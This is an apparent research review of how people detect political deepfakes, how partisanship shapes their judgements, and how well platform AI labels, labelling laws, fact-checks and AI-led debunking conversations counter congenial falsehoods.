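Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues separated the two cues by presenting the same speeches in different formats (*Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, 2024). In the first of their five experiments, 501 people judged 32 short speeches attributed to Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fake. Impersonators read the fake speeches aloud, and software matched the politicians' lips to the sound. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, an audio clip, a video or some combination of these.

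People who saw only a transcript were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 81% of the time with audio and 86% with video and sound. Another 41,313 people, who found the experiment online, were right about transcripts 43% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of what people got right came from how the speaker looked and sounded.

That advantage shrinks as the technology improves. In the second experiment, Groh and colleagues gave the same fake speeches either an impersonator's voice or a synthetic one made with 2023 software. People spotted 83% of the fakes with an impersonator's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic voice. Another experiment put an impersonator's voice over genuine footage. People recognised the impersonator about 85% of the time from the voice alone, but only about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage.

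In most of these experiments, people knew they were looking for fakes. In the fifth, 200 people who weren't looking for fakes wrote down what came to mind after each item. They voiced suspicion about 32% of the fake videos and 6% of the real ones. With audio alone, they voiced suspicion about 13% of the fakes and 9% of the real clips, so they hardly distinguished synthetic voices from real ones.

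Viewers judge whether someone would say something by what they already think of that person. The real clip that people most often mistook for a fake was a recording of Barack Obama, unaware that the microphone was on, talking to the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev. The fake that fooled the most people had Donald Trump talking about his phenomenal respect for women. Presumably people thought the fake sounded like Trump but didn't expect Obama to say what he said to Medvedev.

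Prior beliefs also affect what a viewer should conclude from a visible flaw, as they affected how much the two residents in the bribery example should trust a label. Two people can notice that a senator's lips are slightly out of sync with the sound and give the flaw the same weight, but the one who finds the remark typical of the senator may still reasonably think the clip is real.

Expectations may even affect whether people notice flaws. Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked 601 people for their thoughts on deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, without mentioning fakery. In the plausible version, Pelosi said that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together. In the two implausible ones, she attacked her own party or praised the other. People who distrusted the plausible version mostly thought Pelosi was insincere,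 but people also doubted the footage in the implausible ones. The researchers had made all the videos from the same footage, so the flaws were probably similar. People seem to have looked for flaws, or given them weight, when the words sounded wrong.

### Genuine clips that partisans rejected

The two experiments in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) did not show the expected tendency of partisans to miss fakes that suit them. The experiments took place in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

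In the first, people scrolled through a feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some people's feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a sketch that was openly an impersonation. The deepfake deceived 42% of the people who saw it, about the same share as the audio (44%) and the text (42%).

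In the second experiment, the same people saw eight news videos and had to say which were fake. They answered correctly about 55% of the time, according to Nieman Lab, which reported on an earlier draft of the paper. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on the deepfakes but disagreed sharply about some of the genuine clips.

| Genuine clip | Democrats who thought it was real | Republicans who thought it was real |
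|---|---|---|
| Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election | 20% | 50% |
| Trump urging caution over COVID-19 | 58% | 81% |
| Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong | 87% | 51% |

The first two rows come from WashU's account of the final paper, and the third comes from the draft. People tended to reject real footage that embarrassed their own side or flattered the other, a mistake that labels on synthetic content can't correct.

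Wishful thinking is only one possible reason for the gap. Some participants may have remembered the clips from the news, and partisans probably see more coverage of the other side's embarrassments than of their own. A Republican who had watched the Obama recording several times on television would already know it was real. Memory would also explain why the parties agreed about the deepfakes, since few people would have seen those on the news. Barari and colleagues point out that the real clips made headlines in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, which should have made them familiar to everyone, but one party's supporters may still have seen a given clip more often than the other's.

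Nieman Lab suggests that some people who answered "fake" may instead have meant "unfair". A Democrat might know that Trump really gave the speech urging caution but think it misrepresents how he handled the pandemic. If so, the survey overstates how many people mistook real footage for AI.

The parties may also have agreed about the deepfakes because of which ones the study used. The one that most people identified (89%) showed Trump announcing his resignation before the election. The one that fewest identified (21%) showed Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. Few people in either party would have believed the first or had a reason to doubt the second. Groh and colleagues, who reused some of the clips, say that these included satirical speeches and discussions of deepfakes. To test whether partisans miss fakes that suit them, researchers need fakes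 that are believable and damaging to one side.

Barari and colleagues based the fake Warren scandals on real hot-mic controversies involving Democratic politicians and wrote them to sound plausible. Nieman Lab reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe them. The difference between the parties was about as large for text and audio as for video, so it had little to do with how well people spotted visual flaws. The finding that partisanship matters only for real videos therefore applies to the task of picking out fakes, and it doesn't show that people scrolling through a feed judge fakes that suit them the same way as fakes that don't.

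### Fakes that viewers agreed with

Sütterlin, Ask and colleagues (2023) found that people were worse at spotting fakes they agreed with. They showed 163 adults clips of politicians from across the political spectrum. Half the clips had been altered with lip-sync software. Participants judged whether each clip was authentic and said whether they agreed with its message. More conservative participants recognised fewer of the fakes, especially when they agreed with what the politician said.

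Sample size explains part of the conflict with Barari and colleagues. A study of 163 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is at least about 0.22, and significant correlations in small studies tend to be overestimates. But a small sample can't explain why Barari and colleagues found no partisan difference on deepfakes in a much larger study. Their thousands of viewers saw only a handful of unusual fakes, and more viewers wouldn't have made those clips more representative.

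The difference in design seems more important. Sütterlin and colleagues asked whether people agreed with each clip, while Barari and colleagues compared people by party. A Republican may disagree with a Republican politician's speech, so party is a cruder measure of whether a clip suits someone. But asking about agreement makes cause and effect harder to separate, because participants who believed that a favourite politician had really made a statement may have been more likely to agree with it.

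People can miss more fakes when the message suits them and still be better at telling those fakes from real clips. Suppose someone accepts 80% of real clips and 40% of fakes when the message suits them, and 55% of real clips and 25% of fakes when it doesn't. The gap between real and fake is 40 points for congenial clips and 30 for the others, so this person is better at telling congenial clips apart and also more willing to believe them. Groh and colleagues cite research that found this pattern with news headlines.

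An AI label on a fake that suits their views should help people who too readily accept what they agree with, if they trust the label. Training them to see flaws would not address that tendency.

These studies suggest that people are readier to accept a plausible fake when it suits them, and readier to dismiss genuine footage when it doesn't. The evidence for the second tendency is stronger. That tendency may also be easier for researchers to detect, because genuine footage has no telltale flaws and viewers must judge it by memory and expectation. If so, supporters of different parties should also disagree more about fakes as visible flaws become rarer, because viewers will have to judge those fakes in the same way.

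### Looking harder after a warning

A warning could help by prompting people to look more closely and see the flaws for themselves. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, using 1,093 people in Britain and a well-made deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise. The content was neutral, so viewers had to judge the video mostly by how he looked and sounded.

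One group watched five genuine videos of Tom Cruise, and another watched four of them and a deepfake. Neither group received a warning. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes, so the deepfake made no detectable difference.

A third group saw the same videos as the second, but learned beforehand what deepfakes are and that at least one of the five was fake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else, and nearly half picked more than one video. The group still showed some ability to find the fake, since about two in five of those who picked a single video were right, twice the 20% expected from guessing.

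Unlike an AI label, this warning didn't say which video was fake. Still, the result suggests that viewers can't check a label by looking at the video. Lewis and colleagues conclude that whether a warning on a particular deepfake works may depend on trust in whoever issued it, and that people may dismiss it as politically biased. A partisan who dismisses the label on a fake that suits their views is unlikely to change their mind by studying the video.

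Warnings that deepfakes exist can also make people doubt real videos as well as fake ones. Ternovski and colleagues showed 1,396 Americans a fictional politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording of an actor, and half saw a deepfake version. Some of the videos had a warning above them that computers can now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said.

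The warning raised viewers' belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when it was a deepfake and by 0.73 points when it was real. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the warning made people more suspicious without helping them tell the versions apart.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people watched genuine footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The same warning raised the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who correctly said Romney had at some point supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

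This change in claim belief is larger than most experiments on AI labels have found, possibly because few people knew Romney's old position and the video was their main evidence for it. The researchers had planned to test whether people reasoned in line with their politics, but by the time of the study Romney had become too divisive among Republicans for a clean test.

The warning resembled alarming news coverage more than a platform's label, and both experiments date from 2020. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, again found that information about generative AI made news less believable, even though people have heard much more about AI since 2020.

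### Newer images and a more suspicious public

The accuracy figures for video come from fakes made with software from 2020 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to how well viewers can spot fakes now. Groh and colleagues used clips of politicians facing the camera and giving a speech, because the software of the time worked best on those. Newer research on still images suggests that people's mistakes have changed too.

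*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* reports an experiment in which 1,800 people judged political images that had circulated on social media. Half the images were AI-made and half were real photographs, with equal numbers favouring each American party. Participants correctly identified 81.8% of the AI images but only 64.1% of the photographs. They called 58.8% of all the images AI-made, although only half were.

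In the older study by Köbis and colleagues, which Appel and Prietzel describe, people instead tended to think videos were authentic. The studies also differ in their images and participants, so the comparison doesn't prove that the public has become more suspicious, but it fits the finding that people have grown more sceptical of visual misinformation over time.

Participants often mistook real photographs for AI images when the photographs conflicted with their politics, much as partisans had rejected real videos in 2020. Memory could also explain part of this, because the photographs had already been online and people may have seen more of those that favoured their own side.

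An accuracy of 82% on AI images is only partly reassuring, because the task told people to expect fakes and some images that circulate on social media are obviously synthetic. *Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* (2026) reports less encouraging results. In two experiments, 890 German speakers saw posts by fictional charities and campaign groups that contained real photographs, labelled AI images or unlabelled AI images. The first sample was mostly young and highly educated, and was good at detecting the AI images. The second used quotas to better match the general population, and the average person in it struggled unless the image carried a label.

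Viewers could not spot the fakes by looking, but labels improved detection considerably. Labels also lowered the credibility of the message and the organisation among people far from the political centre. This result groups the far left with the far right whatever the post's message, so it isn't evidence about content that confirms what people already think. But it suggests that people with stronger views may respond differently to a label even when it correctly describes how the image was made.

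People may also forget what they notice. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, some with a credit or label. Afterwards, participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

### What training can achieve, and for whom

The most impressive training result comes from an experiment with 94 people, cited by Groh and colleagues, in which training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. But participants judged 25 deepfakes and only four real videos, so someone who called every video fake would have scored 86%. The training may have taught people to see flaws, or it may only have made them say "fake" more often, as the warning in the Romney experiment did.

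Groh and colleagues' results show how easily general suspicion can be mistaken for skill at spotting fakes. In the experiment that asked participants only what came to mind, those who first saw an obvious deepfake voiced suspicion about more of the later fakes (by 7.4 percentage points), but also about more of the real items (by 6.3 points). A test of training therefore has to include plenty of genuine footage and report the mistakes people make on it.

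Practice helps a little when people find out whether they were right. In Groh and colleagues' first experiment, participants saw the answer after each speech, and their accuracy rose by 0.12 points per speech, or nearly 4 points over 32 speeches. In the second and third experiments, participants got no answers until the end, and accuracy didn't improve. People scrolling through a feed rarely learn which pictures fooled them, so they probably won't improve much from experience alone.

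Broader knowledge seems to help more than a brief lesson. Barari and colleagues found that short messages about deepfakes only sometimes reduced their effects, and only somewhat. Digital literacy helped more. According to WashU, detection accuracy was roughly 25% higher with each additional unit on their digital literacy measure. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, people who knew more about generative AI were better mainly at recognising synthetic images. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were better at recognising both synthetic images and real photographs. These are correlations, however, and people who already have such knowledge and habits may differ in other ways from people who would acquire them in a course.

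Open-mindedness may matter most when content supports what the viewer already believes. Taber and Lodge found that people spend longer looking for faults in political arguments they oppose. Someone who learns to check hands, shadows and lip movements could likewise use the skill mainly on pictures that offend them, and get better at rejecting footage they dislike while still accepting fakes that suit them. A course could counter this by having people examine clips that favour their own side and by including real clips that embarrass it.

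This kind of training suits people who have time to examine a file and a reason to be careful, such as journalists, moderators and people who run busy community pages. It is less useful to someone glancing at a phone. Sütterlin and colleagues found that people were considerably less likely to recognise deepfakes on phones and tablets than on desktop computers. Older adults did worse than younger ones in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, so they may have more to gain from training. But lessons about particular flaws will go out of date when newer software removes those flaws.

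## Whether labels reach the content that matters

People glancing at a phone rarely recognise a well-made fake, so most viewers need a label to know it is fake. In most experiments, researchers show participants a labelled post and little else. On a real platform, the label may be missing or placed where few people look.

### One video on its way to a viewer

On 21 January 2026, Senator John Cornyn posted an AI-made video portraying Wesley Hunt, a rival for the Republican nomination in Texas, as a "show dog". The Texas Tribune reports that the video was more sophisticated than other AI ads in the race and did not disclose the use of AI. Suppose someone makes a similar video with Sora, the video app OpenAI launched in autumn 2025, and posts it on a large platform.

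AI-generated files may lack a mark from the start. Sora attached Content Credentials and a visible logo to its videos, but the version for software developers added neither, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Some paying users could download videos without the logo, and services that removed it soon appeared. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found in its audit *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to pictures and videos from its own AI site, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group that runs the standard.

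A platform needs a detector to read a file's watermark. OpenAI put an invisible watermark in Sora videos but kept the detector for internal use. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors. This problem may ease as companies share a system. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among Google's partners on its SynthID watermark.

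Uploading a video can also remove the data that identifies it as AI-generated. The Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that its Content Credentials were intact, and posted it to eight platforms with their default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The label read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. One video can't show how often platforms fail, but because all eight removed the credentials, the removal seems to be a routine result of how they handled uploads.

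Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the record but sometimes use the data only internally.

If the platform's software doesn't detect AI content, a label depends on the uploader disclosing it. Cornyn's video had no disclosure, while YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice appeared on a parody showing Donald Trump as a baby, which few viewers would have taken for real. YouTube has since begun labelling AI-generated videos whether or not their creators disclose them, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, but it must still recognise the videos as AI-made.

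### How much content platforms label

Five audits from 2025 and 2026 measured how often labels appear. Some testers uploaded their own AI content, and others looked for AI content already circulating.

| Audit | Material | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | AI content in TikTok search results | About half |
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | 13 AI posts in Instagram search results | 23% |
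| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Science Feedback, October 2025 | AI-made misinformation on major platforms in four EU countries | 16.5% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, tested on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |

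In the first of Indicator's two audits, Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. By March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. YouTube labelled roughly half of the test content and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

Whether a platform labelled a file depended partly on which company's tool had made it and partly on the device used to upload it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, so the content they missed came from Google's and Meta's tools.

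These tests used new files from three well-known companies that had promised to mark their output. Fakes in circulation may have lost their metadata or never had any, so the tests may overstate how often platforms label them.

Partners of Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, drew random samples of real posts on topics of public interest in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, giving more weight to posts that more people had seen. Professional fact-checkers then judged which were false or misleading. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation had any visible label.

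The published figures by platform are 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. They add up to almost exactly the overall figure, so each is probably the platform's contribution to that figure rather than its own labelling rate. If so, about 85% of the labels were on TikTok. The fact-checkers saw no labels on Instagram or X.

All these audits predate August 2026, when new EU duties began, and most predate YouTube's automatic labels. Coverage may have improved since, but a platform's announcement is weak evidence of that. Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn had all promised to use Content Credentials for labelling before the Post and Indicator tested them.

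### Labels that viewers overlook

Even when a post has a label, the label may be hard to see. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues at the research group AI Forensics, examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #trump and #zelensky, in Spain, Germany and Poland. On TikTok, uploaders often put their disclosure in a long list of hashtags, which TikTok's rules allow. Instagram's label didn't appear in the web version, and in the app it often took a second tap to see it.

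Campaigns can put the disclosure in the video itself, so that it remains even if uploading the video removes its metadata. But the words "AI Generated" in the Talarico ad were so tiny that many voters might miss them, according to The American Prospect.

We know much less about how many people notice labels while scrolling than about how many posts have one. Some participants in the Wittenberg and Brennen experiments missed labels even in a survey. Labels should be easier to miss in a busy feed, though people who see the same label every day may learn to recognise it at a glance.

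Platform data could settle the matter, but the public figures are poor. *Labeling AI content*, an unofficial copy of a disclosure by Meta, covers 29 days in October 2024. Users viewed labels on more than 360 million pieces of Facebook content, but across all of Meta's apps they acted on the labels of only about 6 million pieces. The breakdown by type of post doesn't match the total, Meta counted posts instead of people, and a "view" may mean only that the label was on the screen. Few people seem to open a label to read more, which is a problem if the useful information is behind it, but the figures don't measure how many people noticed the label.

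### What the law requires, and of whom

Laws on AI labels can apply to the company that makes the generator, the platform that shows the content, or the person who posts it. A law that applies to only one of them may leave the others free to remove the label.

| Law | Generators | Platforms | People who post |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Add machine-readable marks | No duty if they only distribute the content | Disclose deepfakes, unless the use is personal and non-professional |
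| China's labelling rules | Add visible labels and hidden marks | Check for marks and label the post | Declare AI-made content |
| India's IT rules | Add visible labels and lasting metadata | Large platforms ask uploaders, check their answers and label the post | Declare AI-made content on large platforms |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Add hidden marks, offer a visible label and provide a free detector | Large platforms show provenance data | No duty under this act |

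In the EU, the main rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light*, 2026), so the duty now covers them too.

Article 50 also requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use AI systems, to tell viewers when content is a deepfake. The European Commission adds that they must disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. A campaign could therefore publish an AI-written essay without a label if its staff edited it.

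A campaign that made the show dog video in Europe would probably count as a deployer. It might have to make only a discreet disclosure, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act* includes a lighter duty for evidently satirical work. A supporter who made the same video as a hobby might not have to disclose anything. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

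The AI Act doesn't require platforms to label what their users upload. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the serious risks their services create, and lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to do so. Regulators can press a platform whose measures seem inadequate, but this is weaker than a duty to label every fake.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how companies can comply with Article 50. It has one section for providers and another for deployers, with an optional EU icon for visible labels. The Commission listed 266 signatories as of 18 November 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the section for providers. The list did not include TikTok, the image generator Midjourney, or xAI, which makes Grok. Companies that have not signed the code must still comply with Article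 50.

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that the rules cover both AI services and platforms that share content. A platform must label any post in which it finds a hidden mark and flag posts it only suspects are AI-made. India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, similarly require large platforms to check what uploaders declare. Both countries therefore put a duty on the companies that decide what viewers see.

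California's act does the same, but later. As amended in October 2025, it set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for generators with more than a million monthly users and 1 January 2027 for large platforms. Platforms will have to make provenance information "conspicuously available" (quoted in the Post) and may not knowingly remove it. That addresses the loss of provenance information that the Post found on all eight platforms. But platforms can only show information that exists, so this rule also fails when a generator adds no mark.

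No federal law requires AI labels on American political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had laws on AI-made media in such ads, most commonly requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Enforcement can come too late to help voters. In July, OPB (2026) reported that Oregon was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate who had lost his primary in May, had broken the state's disclosure law with a series of AI videos.

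### The effect across all exposures

Experiments usually estimate what a label does when it is on the post. To estimate the effect on everyone who sees a fake, with or without a label, multiply three numbers:

effect across all exposures = share labelled × share of viewers who notice × effect on those who notice.

The share of content labelled can come from the audits. The share of people who notice the label has not been measured well, so the table uses an assumed value of half. For the effect on belief, the table uses −0.20 SD, which is near the middle of the estimates for a plain "AI-generated" label. Those estimates ranged from −0.14 to about −0.27 SD in the American and German experiments that found a drop.

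| Case | Share labelled | Share who notice | Effect on those who notice | Effect across all exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made misinformation in Europe | 16.5% | 50% (assumed) | −0.20 SD | −0.017 SD |
| The same, with a label half as effective | 16.5% | 50% (assumed) | −0.10 SD (assumed) | −0.008 SD |
| Best platforms in March 2026 | 67% | 50% (assumed) | −0.20 SD | −0.067 SD |
| Every fake labelled and every label noticed | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | −0.20 SD | −0.20 SD |

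In the first case, a viewer sees and notices a label in only about one exposure in twelve, and belief drops by an average of about 0.02 points on the five-point scale used in earlier examples. The second case assumes that labels are half as effective on congenial content, which existing experiments neither establish nor rule out. This would reduce the average drop, already close to zero, to about 0.01 points.

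The calculation slightly understates the effect on people who notice the label, because the experimental averages include some people who missed it. If 80% of participants noticed it (another assumption), the effect on them would be −0.25 SD, and the result in the first case would be −0.021 SD instead of −0.017. A larger uncertainty is whether labelled posts get as many views as unlabelled ones. Science Feedback's 16.5% seems to be a share of posts, and a few unlabelled videos with huge audiences would bring the labelled share of views below that.

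The total also leaves out the possibility that people may believe unlabelled fakes more when other posts carry labels. The German experiment's estimates imply that, at 16.5% coverage, this effect would cancel 60% to 100% of the benefit.

Wider coverage could increase the effect of labels the most. Labelling every fake would multiply the effect in the first case by six, while getting every viewer to notice the label would only double it. Better wording would help less. Even the most effective label in the Wittenberg experiments (−0.34 SD) would lower average belief by only 0.028 SD if it appeared on 16.5% of posts and half of viewers noticed it.

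### Whether deceptive partisan content escapes

Harmful posts are probably less likely to be labelled than harmless ones, because the people with the most reason to avoid a label can choose a generator that adds no marks. An average coverage rate would then overstate the share of harmful posts that carry labels.

Science Feedback's October 2025 audit fits this expectation. It found labels on 16.5% of AI-made misinformation, about half the rate that Indicator found for its test posts that autumn. But the two audits covered different platforms and countries, and Indicator's posts came straight from the generators. The gap could therefore reflect how copying and reposting affect any file, whether or not people mean to deceive. To isolate the effect of deception, auditors would have to compare false and accurate AI posts from the same platforms.

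Most of that misinformation wasn't partisan, either. Health was the largest topic among the AI-made falsehoods on TikTok and YouTube, and only about 12% of all misinformation in the study, AI-made or not, concerned national politics. A fake doctor selling supplements may escape labelling for the same reasons as a fake of a politician, but the study doesn't show that both go unlabelled at the same rate.

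Political advertising gives more direct evidence about partisan content. By September 2026, researchers had identified 164 American political ads made or enhanced with AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Of these, 69% had no AI disclaimer, and the ads without one accounted for 78% of the spending. The true share without a disclaimer was probably higher, because the team found ads partly by searching for disclaimers.

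Disclosure also seems to have become less common as AI ads spread. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* counted 33 AI ads, 48% of them with a disclaimer. If the later total includes all 33, only about 27% of the ads added since then had one. Some of this drop may be due to the team getting better at finding unlabelled ads. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, put the number of identified ads at more than 200 by late October.

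An ad without a disclaimer may not be deceptive, because the count includes ads that used AI for some of their visuals, such as a background, as well as deepfakes. The figures cover only disclaimers inside the ads, which ran on television and online, so they don't show how often platforms added their own labels. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads and Democratic ones 11%, but the total doesn't give a disclosure rate for each side.

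The evidence is weakest on whether unlabelled fakes reach people who already agree with them. None of these audits recorded viewers' prior beliefs. A politician's followers mostly support that politician, so if the politician posts an unlabelled fake attacking an opponent, supporters will probably see it first. They may then repost it from personal accounts, and the EU's disclosure duty for deployers generally doesn't cover those reposts.

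## What else weakens congenial falsehoods

A remedy for congenial falsehoods has to make people less confident in false claims that fit their existing views. Ideally, the effect would also last and wouldn't change their belief in true claims. Researchers have barely tested whether AI labels do this. They have tested several other remedies more thoroughly, though mostly on written falsehoods rather than AI-generated images.

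### Fact-checks that explain what is false

Unlike an AI label, a fact-check can give evidence against the claim itself. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Viorela Dan reports an experiment with 2,085 people. It tested fakes that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Some were deepfakes, some were videos altered with ordinary editing, and some were only text. Both kinds of video lowered people's opinion of the politician and their intention to vote for them, but the text did not. A journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it.

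In the earlier experiment with fake speeches by Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, by contrast, fact-checks failed to repair the politicians' reputations. Viewers mostly found those speeches hard to believe from the start, so a fact-check had little belief to remove. The results may differ because an invented bribe can seem plausible until someone checks it. But Dan's figures are averages over people who would have welcomed the scandal and people who would not, so they don't establish that fact-checks work on people who would have welcomed it.

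Fact-checkers can also address genuine footage presented in a false context by reporting where and when it was filmed. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared false text, AI images and out-of-context videos in an experiment with 982 Americans. For falsehoods about the disappearance of flight MH370, the format made no difference to credibility. For falsehoods about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, people found the videos more credible than the text or the images.

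*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments on fake images that recorded whether the images fit participants' existing views. In April 2025, the researchers showed 1,018 Dutch adults a post with one of ten AI-generated images. Five images exaggerated the effects of climate change, such as one of the Frisian Islands under water. The other five were anti-immigration, such as one of refugees camping in a public park. One group saw no notice. The others saw a notice saying that the photo was AI-generated and the claim misleading. The researchers attributed the notice to an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other readers.

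The notices made little difference overall. Average agreement with the false claim was 3.07 on a seven-point scale without a notice and between 2.69 and 2.84 with one, a gap that could be due to chance. On the immigration posts, though, the readers' notice lowered agreement from 3.31 to 2.56. It also lowered the image's credibility most among people who opposed immigration. The published coefficients imply that credibility fell by about one point among viewers one standard deviation more hostile to immigration than average, and hardly at all among those one standard deviation less hostile.

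This study is close to the missing test of labels on congenial content, because the researchers measured attitudes beforehand and asked about the claim itself. They found no sign that people cling to fakes that suit them. But each group that saw an immigration post had only about 130 people, and the researchers tested many combinations of notice, topic and attitude. People who were friendlier to immigrants also gave the fakes low ratings from the start, so their ratings had less room to fall. On the climate posts, prior attitudes did not detectably change how well the notices worked. Because even the AI system's notice labeled the claim misleading, the result may not apply to a plain "AI-generated" label.

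### Arguing with a believer's own reasons

A published fact-check gives everyone the same argument, although people may believe the same claim for different reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested a more personal approach on 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

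In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one. In the debunking group, 27.4% of people ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference in belief was 12.3 points.

The change also lasted. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable return of belief. Some people didn't reply, but even if all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still be 12.7 points. In contrast, the warnings Grady and colleagues tested lost much of their effect within two weeks. People may remember an argument about the evidence better than a warning that a story is false.

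The conversations seem to have done little to weaken true beliefs, though the evidence is limited. In 1.2% of cases, people named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme, and the conversation didn't detectably lower their belief in it. A professional fact-checker who reviewed 128 of the model's claims rated 127 as true.

All the participants believed the theory they discussed, so the content was congenial in that sense, but they didn't necessarily want the theory to be true. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues point out in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) that the most common subject in these experiments was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which probably matters little to most people's lives today.

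Some of the 2024 results concern beliefs that people are more likely to be attached to. Belief in fraud at the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group, and belief in COVID-19 conspiracies fell by 11.8. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was smaller, at 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4). Attachment to a belief therefore seems to reduce the conversation's effect but not eliminate it.

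In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested what makes the conversations work. In an experiment with 1,290 believers, an ordinary debunking conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Other changes made no detectable difference, including presenting the exchange as a debate and telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects from these changes, but it could have detected an effect that removed more than about half of the drop in belief.

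A second experiment, with 903 people, replaced the conversation with a single written message that addressed the person's own reasons. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%). Someone who won't spend eight minutes with a chatbot might still read one message. The full conversation's effect was an estimated 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, but the difference wasn't significant (10.2 points smaller to 1.2 points larger).

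Both experiments dealt mainly with theories that people have spent years refuting, but a fake may appear hours after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking conversations within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first study and 1,042 in the second already suspected a conspiracy. Compared with an unrelated chat, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump study and 7.5 in the Kirk study.

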